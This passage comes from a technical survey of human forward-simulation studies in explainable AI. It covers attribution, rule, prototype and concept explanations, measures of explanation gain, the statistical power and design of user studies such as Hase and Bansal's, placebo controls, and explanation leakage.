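# Human forward-simulation studies: do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

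## What it means to simulate a model

A forward-simulation study tests explanations of a machine-learning model by asking people to predict what the model will do. Participants first study examples of the model's behaviour, with or without explanations. The experimenter then gives them new inputs and asks them to predict the model's outputs. If participants who saw explanations predict better than those who saw only examples, they learned something about the model from the explanations.

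Many of these studies use classifiers. A classifier takes an input (a photograph, a film review, a row in a table of loan applicants) and outputs one label from a fixed set, usually with a score for each label. Its behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit labelled examples. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and a person can't learn why it labelled one application "reject" by reading them.

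Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two ways to make models interpretable. One is transparency, which means a person can understand how the model itself works. The other is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate procedure to extract useful information from a finished model that remains opaque. Post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, because nobody has to simplify the model. But the explanation is separate from the model, so it may not match what the model does.

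### What the common explanations contain

Many post-hoc explanations come from attribution methods, which score each part of an input (word, pixel, column) by its influence on the output. A well-known one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME requires only the ability to run the explained model, meaning the model whose outputs participants will later try to predict. To explain the output for one text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the explained model on every copy, and fits a small linear formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises

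$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the explained model's probability for the class on the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in that copy. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original text $x$. The weights $w$ are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps it readable.

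Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that labels a patient as having flu, where sneezing and headache get positive weights and "no fatigue" gets a negative one. A more telling example is their classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who knew this could probably predict the classifier's output on posts where a reader who focused on the theology would get it wrong.

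For images, the simplest attribution method is a gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the fact that any smooth function looks linear close up. Near a particular image $I_0$, the network's score for class $c$ is roughly

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the size of $w$ at each pixel, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. As with LIME, the approximation is local. Lipton points out that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

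Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and averages it over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k^c$ per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

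$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

$L^c$ is a coarse heatmap (14 by 14 cells in some of the networks they used) that looks blurry when enlarged to the size of the image, but it is specific to the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat. Two earlier pixel-level methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, gave nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog".

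Some explanations take forms other than scores. The Anchors method outputs a rule, which is a set of conditions under which the model's output almost always stays the same. Its precursor, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defined a rule's precision as the expected share of inputs meeting the conditions that get the same output as the original input. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words in a restaurant review were enough for a positive output with precision 0.97, and the rule applied to about 12% of cases (a coverage of 0.12).

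Prototype explanations compare the input with stored cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches from its training images. One picture of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow's head. The classifier adds up such similarities to produce its output, so the explanation is part of the computation.

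Concept explanations connect a model's output to an idea people already have, such as stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. The method reports the fraction of zebra images whose zebra score rises when that activity is pushed slightly in the "striped" direction. This fraction describes a whole class, while LIME and the heatmaps describe one input at a time.

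### Two senses of simulatability

Lipton used the word simulatability for a strict kind of transparency, in which a person can take a model's input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Whether a model qualifies depends on its size, so a linear model with a handful of columns is simulatable but one with thousands is not. Lipton adds that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term this way, applying it to shallow decision trees and short formulas.

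The experiments use a looser sense of "simulate", which goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). They complained that the field judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives into three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal proxy such as a model's sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once human experiments had validated that kind of model.

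They suggested three tasks for the human-grounded level. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and must work out the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they get an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

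In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the counterfactual simulation task. Asking people to invent edits is hard to do at scale, so they edited the inputs themselves and had participants predict the model's output for the edited input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still uses their definition. Simulatability in this experimental sense is how well someone can predict a model's outputs on given inputs. A network too large to step through by hand can score well, provided its behaviour on those inputs follows a pattern people can learn.

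### The explanation gain

People can often predict a model fairly well with no explanation at all, so a raw accuracy says little. What matters is the difference that the explanations make. Write $f(x)$ for the explained model's output on a test input $x$. Write $h_E(x)$ for the prediction of a simulator (whoever does the predicting) who has studied examples with explanations, and $h_0(x)$ for the prediction after the same examples without them. Then

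$$\text{explanation gain} = P\bigl(h_E(x) = f(x)\bigr) - P\bigl(h_0(x) = f(x)\bigr)$$

and the second term is the no-explanation baseline.

The following case is invented. A bank's classifier rejects an applicant whenever existing debt exceeds half of yearly income, and no other column affects the output. Nora does not know this. She studies four past applications:

| Yearly income | Debt | Years in job | Classifier's output |
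|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 9 | approve |
| 50,000 | 15,000 | 8 | approve |
| 24,000 | 18,000 | 1 | reject |
| 28,000 | 20,000 | 2 | reject |

Any of the three columns would separate the approvals from the rejections here, and Nora chooses years in the job. She predicts the classifier's decision correctly on 12 of 20 new applications, so her baseline accuracy is 0.60. In one of her errors, she predicts approval for a man with 12 years in his job, an income of 55,000 and a debt of 40,000, but the classifier rejects him.

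She then returns to the same four applications, each now with an attribution chart that shows a long bar for debt, a shorter one for income and none for years in the job. She drops her theory and starts predicting "reject" for large debts. Now she gets 15 of the 20 right, or 0.75, so the explanation gain is 0.15. She is still wrong about a woman who earns 90,000 and owes 36,000. She predicts "reject" because the debt is well above the 20,000 owed by a rejected applicant in the examples she studied, but the classifier approves because the debt is only 40% of the woman's income. The charts showed her which columns the classifier uses but not how it combines them.

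(A real study would have to rule out that Nora simply improved with practice. It would also have to guard against leakage, where a chart shown beside a test application gives the answer away.)

Suppose the man with 12 years in his job would have repaid the loan. "Reject" is still the correct answer for Nora, because the score compares her prediction with the classifier's output, not with what the man would have done. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study with bird photographs, scores participants separately on identifying the species and predicting the model's output. A participant can name the species correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the species.

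In a counterfactual version, Nora would see the third application with its output and chart, then predict the model's output if the debt were 8,000 instead of 18,000. The correct answer is "approve".

Some papers report the improvement on another scale. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides one accuracy by the other, which would give Nora 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. A simulator who went from 0.40 to 0.50 would have the same ratio but a gain of only 0.10, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

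### Why prediction counts as evidence of understanding

Colin and colleagues start from linear classifiers, which people usually call interpretable. They suggest this is because a user can form a mental picture of such a classifier and work out its output for any input. They generalise that a person understands the rules a model follows if they can use those rules to predict its output correctly. The test inputs have to be new, because otherwise people could answer from memory. Predictions can also be checked and found wrong, which is an advantage over asking people whether they feel they understand.

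Hase and Bansal take successful prediction to show that a person understands why the model produces its outputs, which seems too strong. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding as several abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They note that a person can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, with no knowledge of its parts, but that changing its behaviour on purpose usually takes more than that.

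*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) objects that a person can replicate a process without understanding it, as in the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of them. The objection is strongest against Lipton's sense of "simulate", since someone could carry out every multiplication in a model and learn nothing about the overall pattern. It also applies to the experiments, though less strongly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a simulated time-series classifier, and some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

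So a good score is partial evidence of understanding. Failure to beat the baseline is stronger evidence that these participants, with the practice they had, did not get a usable rule from the explanation, whatever it contained.

Mechanistic interpretability concerns the abilities of explaining and designing. It explains a model's behaviour by its internal components and their interactions. Speith and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Cammarata and colleagues that tried to reverse-engineer a neural network well enough to set its connection weights by hand. An account that complete ought to also help people predict what the network will do, so simulation tests are relevant to the field's claims.

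### Faithfulness, trust and liking

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output; some papers call it correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a heatmap over a text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the model when the heatmap looks sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights are random. Better performance with an explanation therefore does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

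Forward simulation is closer to faithfulness than that example suggests, because predictions are compared with the model's own output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list it as a way to turn an explanation into decisions that researchers can compare with the model's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model as the predictor. When the predictor is a person, however, the score also depends on whether people can use the explanation. Colin and colleagues observe that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless to a reader. A low explanation gain can therefore come from an unfaithful explanation or from a faithful one that people cannot use, and the score alone does not show which.

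Trusting a model is also different from being able to predict it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one output enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. Being able to predict a model can undermine both kinds of trust. For example, someone who learns that the newsgroup classifier depends on the word "Posting" has good reason to stop using it. People can also come to trust a model more without understanding it better. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to admissions offices that cite "leadership" for choices that are in fact discriminatory.

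Liking an explanation also doesn't show that it helps. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate the quality of explanations, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), people judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. They preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the system had recognised, but they caught its errors more often when the explanation showed similar plates of food. In a separate experiment, where people only had to predict the system's answer, they preferred the explanations that showed similar plates.

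## How to isolate the effect of an explanation

Before 2020, several researchers asked people to predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations, and accuracy was often high. It was hard to tell how much the explanations had helped, because participants could also improve with practice or match the model by knowing the right answer to the task.

### What earlier tests left uncontrolled

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) compared their rule-based explanations with LIME, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student browsed 10 of a classifier's outputs without explanations, then predicted its output on 10 random test cases. The student predicted 10 more cases after seeing one explanation, and another 10 after seeing a second. Students were told to predict only when very confident, and could answer "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues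 reported precision (the share of a student's predictions that were correct) and coverage (the share of cases for which the student made a prediction).

The table gives their figures for a classifier that predicts personal income and one that predicts re-arrest after prison. The last column is precision times coverage, which is roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

| Classifier | Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Correct, of all cases |
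|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% |
| Income | one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% |
| Re-arrest | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% |
| Re-arrest | one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% |

Precision on cases that people choose to answer can't be compared with accuracy on all cases. Students who saw anchors had high precision on the cases they answered, but they skipped more than half. If students had tossed a coin for every case they skipped, accuracy on income would still have been highest with anchors, at 72% against 66% for LIME and 54% for no explanation. On re-arrest it would have been lowest with anchors, at 62% against 77% and 71%. There is still a good argument for measuring precision, because somebody who is often confident and wrong about a model doesn't understand it,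 and an explanation that shows people where their knowledge stops is useful.

The order of the rounds is also a problem, because every student did the round without explanations first, so practice also helped them in the later rounds. No group did the later rounds without explanations, so the study didn't measure how much practice helped.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports a much larger test. Crowdworkers read film reviews or newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted, then guessed the classifier's output for that same text. The highlighted words were the ones an attribution method ranked as most influential, except in one condition, where they were random. On film reviews, workers guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights and 85% with the version of LIME that used the most samples.

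Nguyen also split the results by whether the classifier had been right. On newsgroup posts that the classifier correctly put in its positive class, workers were 66% accurate when ten random words were highlighted and 65% accurate when the ten words were chosen by a real method (deleting each word and measuring the effect). On posts that it wrongly put in the negative class, they were 51% accurate with random words and 75% with the real method. When the classifier was right, workers could read the post and answer for themselves, so the explanation helped little, and most of the information about the explanations came from the classifier's mistakes. The experiment had no true no-explanation baseline, because no group read the texts without highlights.

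### The tests that Hase and Bansal built

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to remove these problems together. Their forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
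4. They predict the outputs for the inputs of phase 2 again.

Participants can't look back at the examples while they predict. Accuracy in phase 2 is the no-explanation baseline, and the change in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4 estimates the gain from explanations. The test inputs are different from the explained examples, which helps keep explanations from revealing the model's answers on the test, since LIME's explanations print a predicted probability.

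The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input with its true label and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version. The edit changes one to three columns at random in a row of data, or swaps up to about five words in a review for words with similar meanings or uses. In the second round, participants see the same items again with an explanation of the output for the original input.

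Everyone has to answer every item in both tests. The Anchors figures were hard to interpret because people could choose which items to answer, so a very narrow rule could score well if people used it only when it obviously applied.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items by model correctness, using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly, someone who knows nothing about the model but judges every review correctly will match its output 90 times. On 100 balanced items, the same person would match only the 50 that the model got right. Answering "positive" every time would also score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits leave the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" scores 50% too.

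Balancing the items mattered because the study's models were 81% accurate on reviews and 83% on tabular data. On an ordinary sample, someone who always guessed the true label would have predicted the models' outputs at those same rates. On the balanced items, participants averaged 63% for reviews and 71% for tabular data before seeing any explanations.

Balancing does change what the score measures. If a model is right with frequency $q$, and a participant predicts its correct outputs with accuracy $a_r$ and its errors with accuracy $a_w$, then

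$$\text{ordinary score} = q\,a_r + (1-q)\,a_w, \qquad \text{balanced score} = \tfrac{1}{2}a_r + \tfrac{1}{2}a_w$$

Suppose an explanation raises $a_w$ from 20% to 40% and leaves $a_r$ at 90%. The balanced score rises from 55% to 65%, but for a model that is right 90% of the time, the ordinary score rises only from 83% to 85%. A balanced test is therefore good at detecting whether people have learned to anticipate mistakes, but its gains don't measure how much better they would do on everyday inputs.

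### What the five methods achieved

Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors and three methods they created or adapted. Their prototype method shows the most similar stored case and the words or columns that mattered for the match. Their decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output. The third, a composite, combines the other four. The text data were single sentences from film reviews, and the tabular data were records of people whose income the model classified as above or below $50,000.

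The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second test with new data and a new method. After exclusions, there were 39 user tests and 2,166 responses, a small sample for ten combinations of method and data. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests for each combination and assigned the remaining participants to the composite method.

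The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
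| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the intervals for LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032) exclude zero. Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data, but the 11.25-point figure pools the two. People often cite the study as evidence that LIME improves forward simulation, but it doesn't quite establish this, because no method has a definite gain in the forward test alone.

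Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME and the composite explanations got the highest ratings, although the composite ones had no definite effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict accuracy in the counterfactual test, but cautioned that this doesn't prove there is no association. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on tabular data. Both intervals just include a gain of five points per rating step, which would be large enough to be useful.

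Two of their test items show more clearly what the explanations did. In one, the model classified the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Before seeing explanations, three of six responses correctly said that the output would stay positive. After LIME or prototype explanations, five of six did. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edit kept the positive words and swapped the negative word for a similar one, so a reader could work out that little would change.

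The other item was originally "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The model's output was again positive. The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output switched to negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations, and no method improved on its own baseline. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed five words, three of which were edited, but all five had weights below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so it was reasonable to infer that the output would stay positive. Both explanations described what had supported the original output, but to predict the new output, people needed to know which words the model needed to keep its output positive.

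### How much a null result shows

The intervals in the table are too wide to show that most explanations don't work. They extend between 8 and 13 points either way, and the composite result on text, for example, is compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. An interval of ±9 points corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a study needs a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 13 points. Across the table, the required gain ranges from 11 to 19 points, so Hase and Bansal could easily have missed a gain of five points in every condition.

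The positive results need the same caution. Two of the table's twenty comparisons are significant at the 5% level. If none of the methods had any effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would be significant about 26% of the time. They aren't independent, since every response counts once by type of data and once by type of test, but the calculation shows that two significant results are not surprising. A strict correction for twenty comparisons would require p below .0025, and neither result is close to that. Low power also inflates significant estimates. With an interval of ±8.83, LIME's estimate had to be almost 9 points to reach significance. If its true gain were 5 points, any significant estimate would have been too high.

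How many responses would settle a gain of that size? Take two separate groups, one with a true accuracy of $p_1 = 0.65$ and one with $p_2 = 0.70$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4375}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}370$$

independent responses. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 for each combination of method and data.

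Responses from one person aren't independent, either. Somebody who has found the right rule gets most items right, and somebody who has misunderstood the explanation gets most of them wrong. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole classes, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

$$1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses in each cluster and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike responses from the same cluster are. According to the guide, most values of $\rho$ fall between 0 and 0.20. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development*, which reports a trial, applies the same correction to repeated measurements, treating each child as a cluster.

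With 32 responses per participant and no correlation among them, 43 people per group would be enough. With $\rho = 0.05$, the multiplier is 2.55, so each group needs about 3,500 responses from 110 people. With $\rho = 0.20$, each group needs about 310 people. Longer tests reduce the number of people needed, but at $\rho = 0.05$ each group still needs at least about 69, however many items each person answers.

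Hase and Bansal accounted for clustering by resampling both people and items when they calculated their confidence intervals. But resampling works poorly with only a few people in a condition, because it can't capture variation among people outside the study, so their intervals may well be too narrow.

Few researchers do this calculation in advance. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that 194 of them (88%) gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Yet 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general.

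The right sample size also depends on the data. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents a software framework for such experiments, calculated sample sizes from a pilot comparison of six conditions. Credit applications required a sample of 154 and re-arrest records required 22,395. The paper attributes this gap to much noisier results on the re-arrest data. But the required sample also becomes very large when the observed differences are close to zero, so the six conditions may simply have hardly differed on the re-arrest data.

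### Testing the same people twice or comparing groups

A before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's needs far fewer responses because each person serves as their own comparison. To detect the same five-point gain, it needs about 620 items answered twice if 20% of the answers switch between right and wrong, or about 930 if 30% do, before any correction for clustering. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also uses this design, with both people and language models as simulators.

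Participants also change between the two rounds, which weakens this comparison. By the second round, they have studied the examples twice and already thought about every test item once, so their scores would rise with practice or fall with fatigue. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, since the examples and test items stay the same. But no group repeated the test without explanations, so the data can't separate the effect of the explanations from practice and fatigue.

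Hase and Bansal's results don't rule out a practice effect. In the forward test, the five changes average about 0.2 points, so practice either did little or fatigue offset it. In the counterfactual test, all five are positive and average about 6 points. One possible reason is that explanations help more when people can see them while predicting. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some participants said this was difficult. But seeing the same item a second time might also produce a small gain for every method. Hase and Bansal did check for regression to the mean, in which people who happen to score low the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time. The largest gains came from conditions whose first-round scores were above average or barely below it, so regression to the mean can't explain much of them.

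Comparing separate groups avoids the effects of order but needs more participants, because some people are better at the task than others. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 335 people online and gave each person either no explanations, charts of how much each column mattered, or attribution charts that also showed which output each column favoured. Everyone trained on 10 cases and then predicted 36 new ones, half with their group's charts visible and half without. They repeated this in a second session. The table compares the group that had no explanations with the group that trained on attribution charts.

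| Data | No explanations | Attributions in training only | Attributions also during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (LIME) | 68.4% | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Forest type (SHAP) | 58.0% | 56.6% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality (LIME) | 61.3% | 66.7% | 83.8% |

SHAP is another attribution method, with output similar to LIME's. The impressive results in the last column reflect leakage as well as understanding, because participants in that condition could add up the bars for each side and read off the likely output. The middle column is the fairer test. Its gains are 11.3, −1.4 and 5.4 points, and none was significant in the pairwise comparisons that Rawshan and colleagues report. The simpler charts, without directions, did produce one significant gain, from 61.3% to 69.1% on the wine data. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who trained with explanations significantly outperformed the others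 when tested without them, but these figures don't support so general a claim.

The gain on income data is almost the same as Hase and Bansal's estimate for LIME on the same dataset, which is mildly encouraging, although the explained model was different and used only five columns. The no-explanation baseline is also less reliable than a sample of 335 suggests, because Rawshan and colleagues randomly assigned people to that group with a probability of only one-seventh, or roughly 16 people per dataset. They also excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check that included questions about reading the explanation charts. If only the groups with charts had to answer those questions, the check may have left more capable people in those groups.

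A between-group experiment can be much bigger. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people in seven groups judged whether texts came from a person or an AI, and one group saw only the texts. They made 14,789 judgements, and the statistical model accounted for repeated answers by the same person and for the difficulty of each text. Participants had to identify the true source of a text rather than predict a model, but a simulation study could use the same design. A study can also combine the two designs by testing everybody twice and giving explanations in the second round to only half of them. The gain from explanations is then the improvement in the group that received them minus the improvement in the group that didn't.

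### Placebo explanations

People who see explanations have more to look at, and may spend longer on each case or take the task more seriously, which could affect their predictions regardless of what the explanations say. To control for this, a study can give a third group placebo explanations, which look real but carry no information about the model, such as a chart with random bars or an explanation borrowed from another input. The difference between the placebo group and the group with no explanation measures the effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation, and the difference between the real and placebo groups measures what the content adds.

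A large experiment from December 2020 tested three common assumptions about interpretability, using a placebo explanation as its control. This is a stricter test than Hase and Bansal's, because an explanation that only makes people concentrate can help more than no explanation but shouldn't help more than a convincing placebo. Attribution methods helped participants only marginally.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) points out that placebos are still unusual in this field. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people agreed with a classifier much more often when given placebo explanations than when given none. A greater tendency to agree with the classifier wouldn't help people predict its outputs on a balanced test where those outputs are hidden, but it could easily inflate measures of trust. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparisons with a control group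 that gets no explanation are flawed when the outcome is satisfaction, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will please people more than none.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used all three conditions, with language models instead of people as judges. Accuracy was 45.0% without explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 47.9% with real explanations, and these differences were well within chance. The judges' average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 without explanations to 3.90 with placebos and 3.95 with real ones. A test with 60 cases can't rule out a modest benefit, but most of the small rise in confidence also appeared with placebos.

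A placebo can also lower people's accuracy, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. Nguyen's random highlights probably did this. On reviews that the classifier had judged correctly, workers only needed to recognise whether the review was favourable, yet those shown random highlights matched the classifier on just 57% of them. People who read a film review normally do better than that. The workers probably took the highlighted words as evidence and were misled by them. If so, much of the 33-point gap between random highlights and LIME arose because the random highlights lowered accuracy.

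Nguyen also varied the amount of noise by replacing some of the top ten words chosen by a gradient method with random words. On reviews that the classifier correctly classified as positive, workers' accuracy fell from 94% with no replacements to 82% with four and 74% with eight. On reviews that it wrongly classified as negative, their accuracy fell from 73% to 65% and then 52%. The decline shows that workers were using the content of the highlights. To measure how accurate they would have been without highlights, the study would have needed a group that read the same reviews with none.

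## Explanations that reveal the model's answer

In the forward test that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, people see an explanation of the same output they have to predict. Hase and Bansal point out that many explanation methods make this task trivial by revealing the answer. Three studies from 2018 and 2019 tested people on the same inputs that the explanations covered. A placebo group doesn't solve this problem, because an explanation that reveals the output will easily outperform a placebo.

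### Three hard cases for a definition

One way to test for leakage is to take the input away. Let $h(e)$ be the prediction of a simulator who sees only $e$, the explanation of the output $f(x)$. A set of explanations leaks if this simulator does better than someone who always names the most common output:

$$P\bigl(h(e) = f(x)\bigr) > \max_c P\bigl(f(x) = c\bigr)$$

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar test to each explanation separately and counts it as leaking if the simulator predicts the model's output correctly. This is easier to use but cruder, because the simulator can guess correctly by luck. If a question has three equally common answers, an explanation with no content would count as leaking about a third of the time.

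Now imagine a heatmap method that highlights one pixel in the left half of the photograph whenever the output is "cat", and one in the right half whenever it is "dog". Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every output without learning anything about the model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call this encoding. In their definition, the choice of what to highlight carries information beyond the highlighted content. They define it for the true label, but it works equally well for the explained model's output. If $v$ is the highlighted part of the input and $a$ is its content, an explanation encodes when

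$$P\bigl(f(x) = c \mid x_v = a,\ \text{method highlights } v\bigr) \neq P\bigl(f(x) = c \mid x_v = a\bigr)$$

This happens in practice. Puli and colleagues cite methods trained on handwritten digits that highlighted a black background pixel whose position predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

Encoding is narrower than leakage. If a classifier labels nearly every film review containing the word "dreadful" as negative, highlighting that word reveals the output. This is leakage but not encoding, because the information comes from the word itself.

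The second case is a LIME display. Hase and Bansal showed participants the selected words with their weights, the baseline, the sum and the predicted output. Removing the sum and the output would have done little to hide the model's answer, because participants could still add up the other numbers. For the review that began "Pretty much sucks", the baseline and the weights of "funny" and "moment" came to 1.04, and the weight of "sucks" was -0.23. The total is about 0.81, well above one half, so the output must be "positive".

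A display can also reveal the model's answer without showing any numbers. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all compute their scores for a chosen class. If the experimenter chooses the class that the model predicted, the display favours that class, and a participant shown a photograph of a cat and a dog can name whichever animal is highlighted. The same bias can make the model's output look more certain than it is. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and an explanation that leaves out "denies" could make a 55% chance of readmission look like 80%.

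Written explanations are harder to classify. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RORA*, where the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A human-written rationale states that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Adding "The answer is True" would obviously leak the answer. But a reader can infer the answer from the three facts alone, so the explanation-only test counts both versions as leaking.

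### When revealing the output is a fault

Hase and colleagues don't think leakage makes an explanation bad. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. High rates are to be expected, since a good reason for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. In ordinary use, people also see the output beside the explanation, so leakage tells them nothing new.

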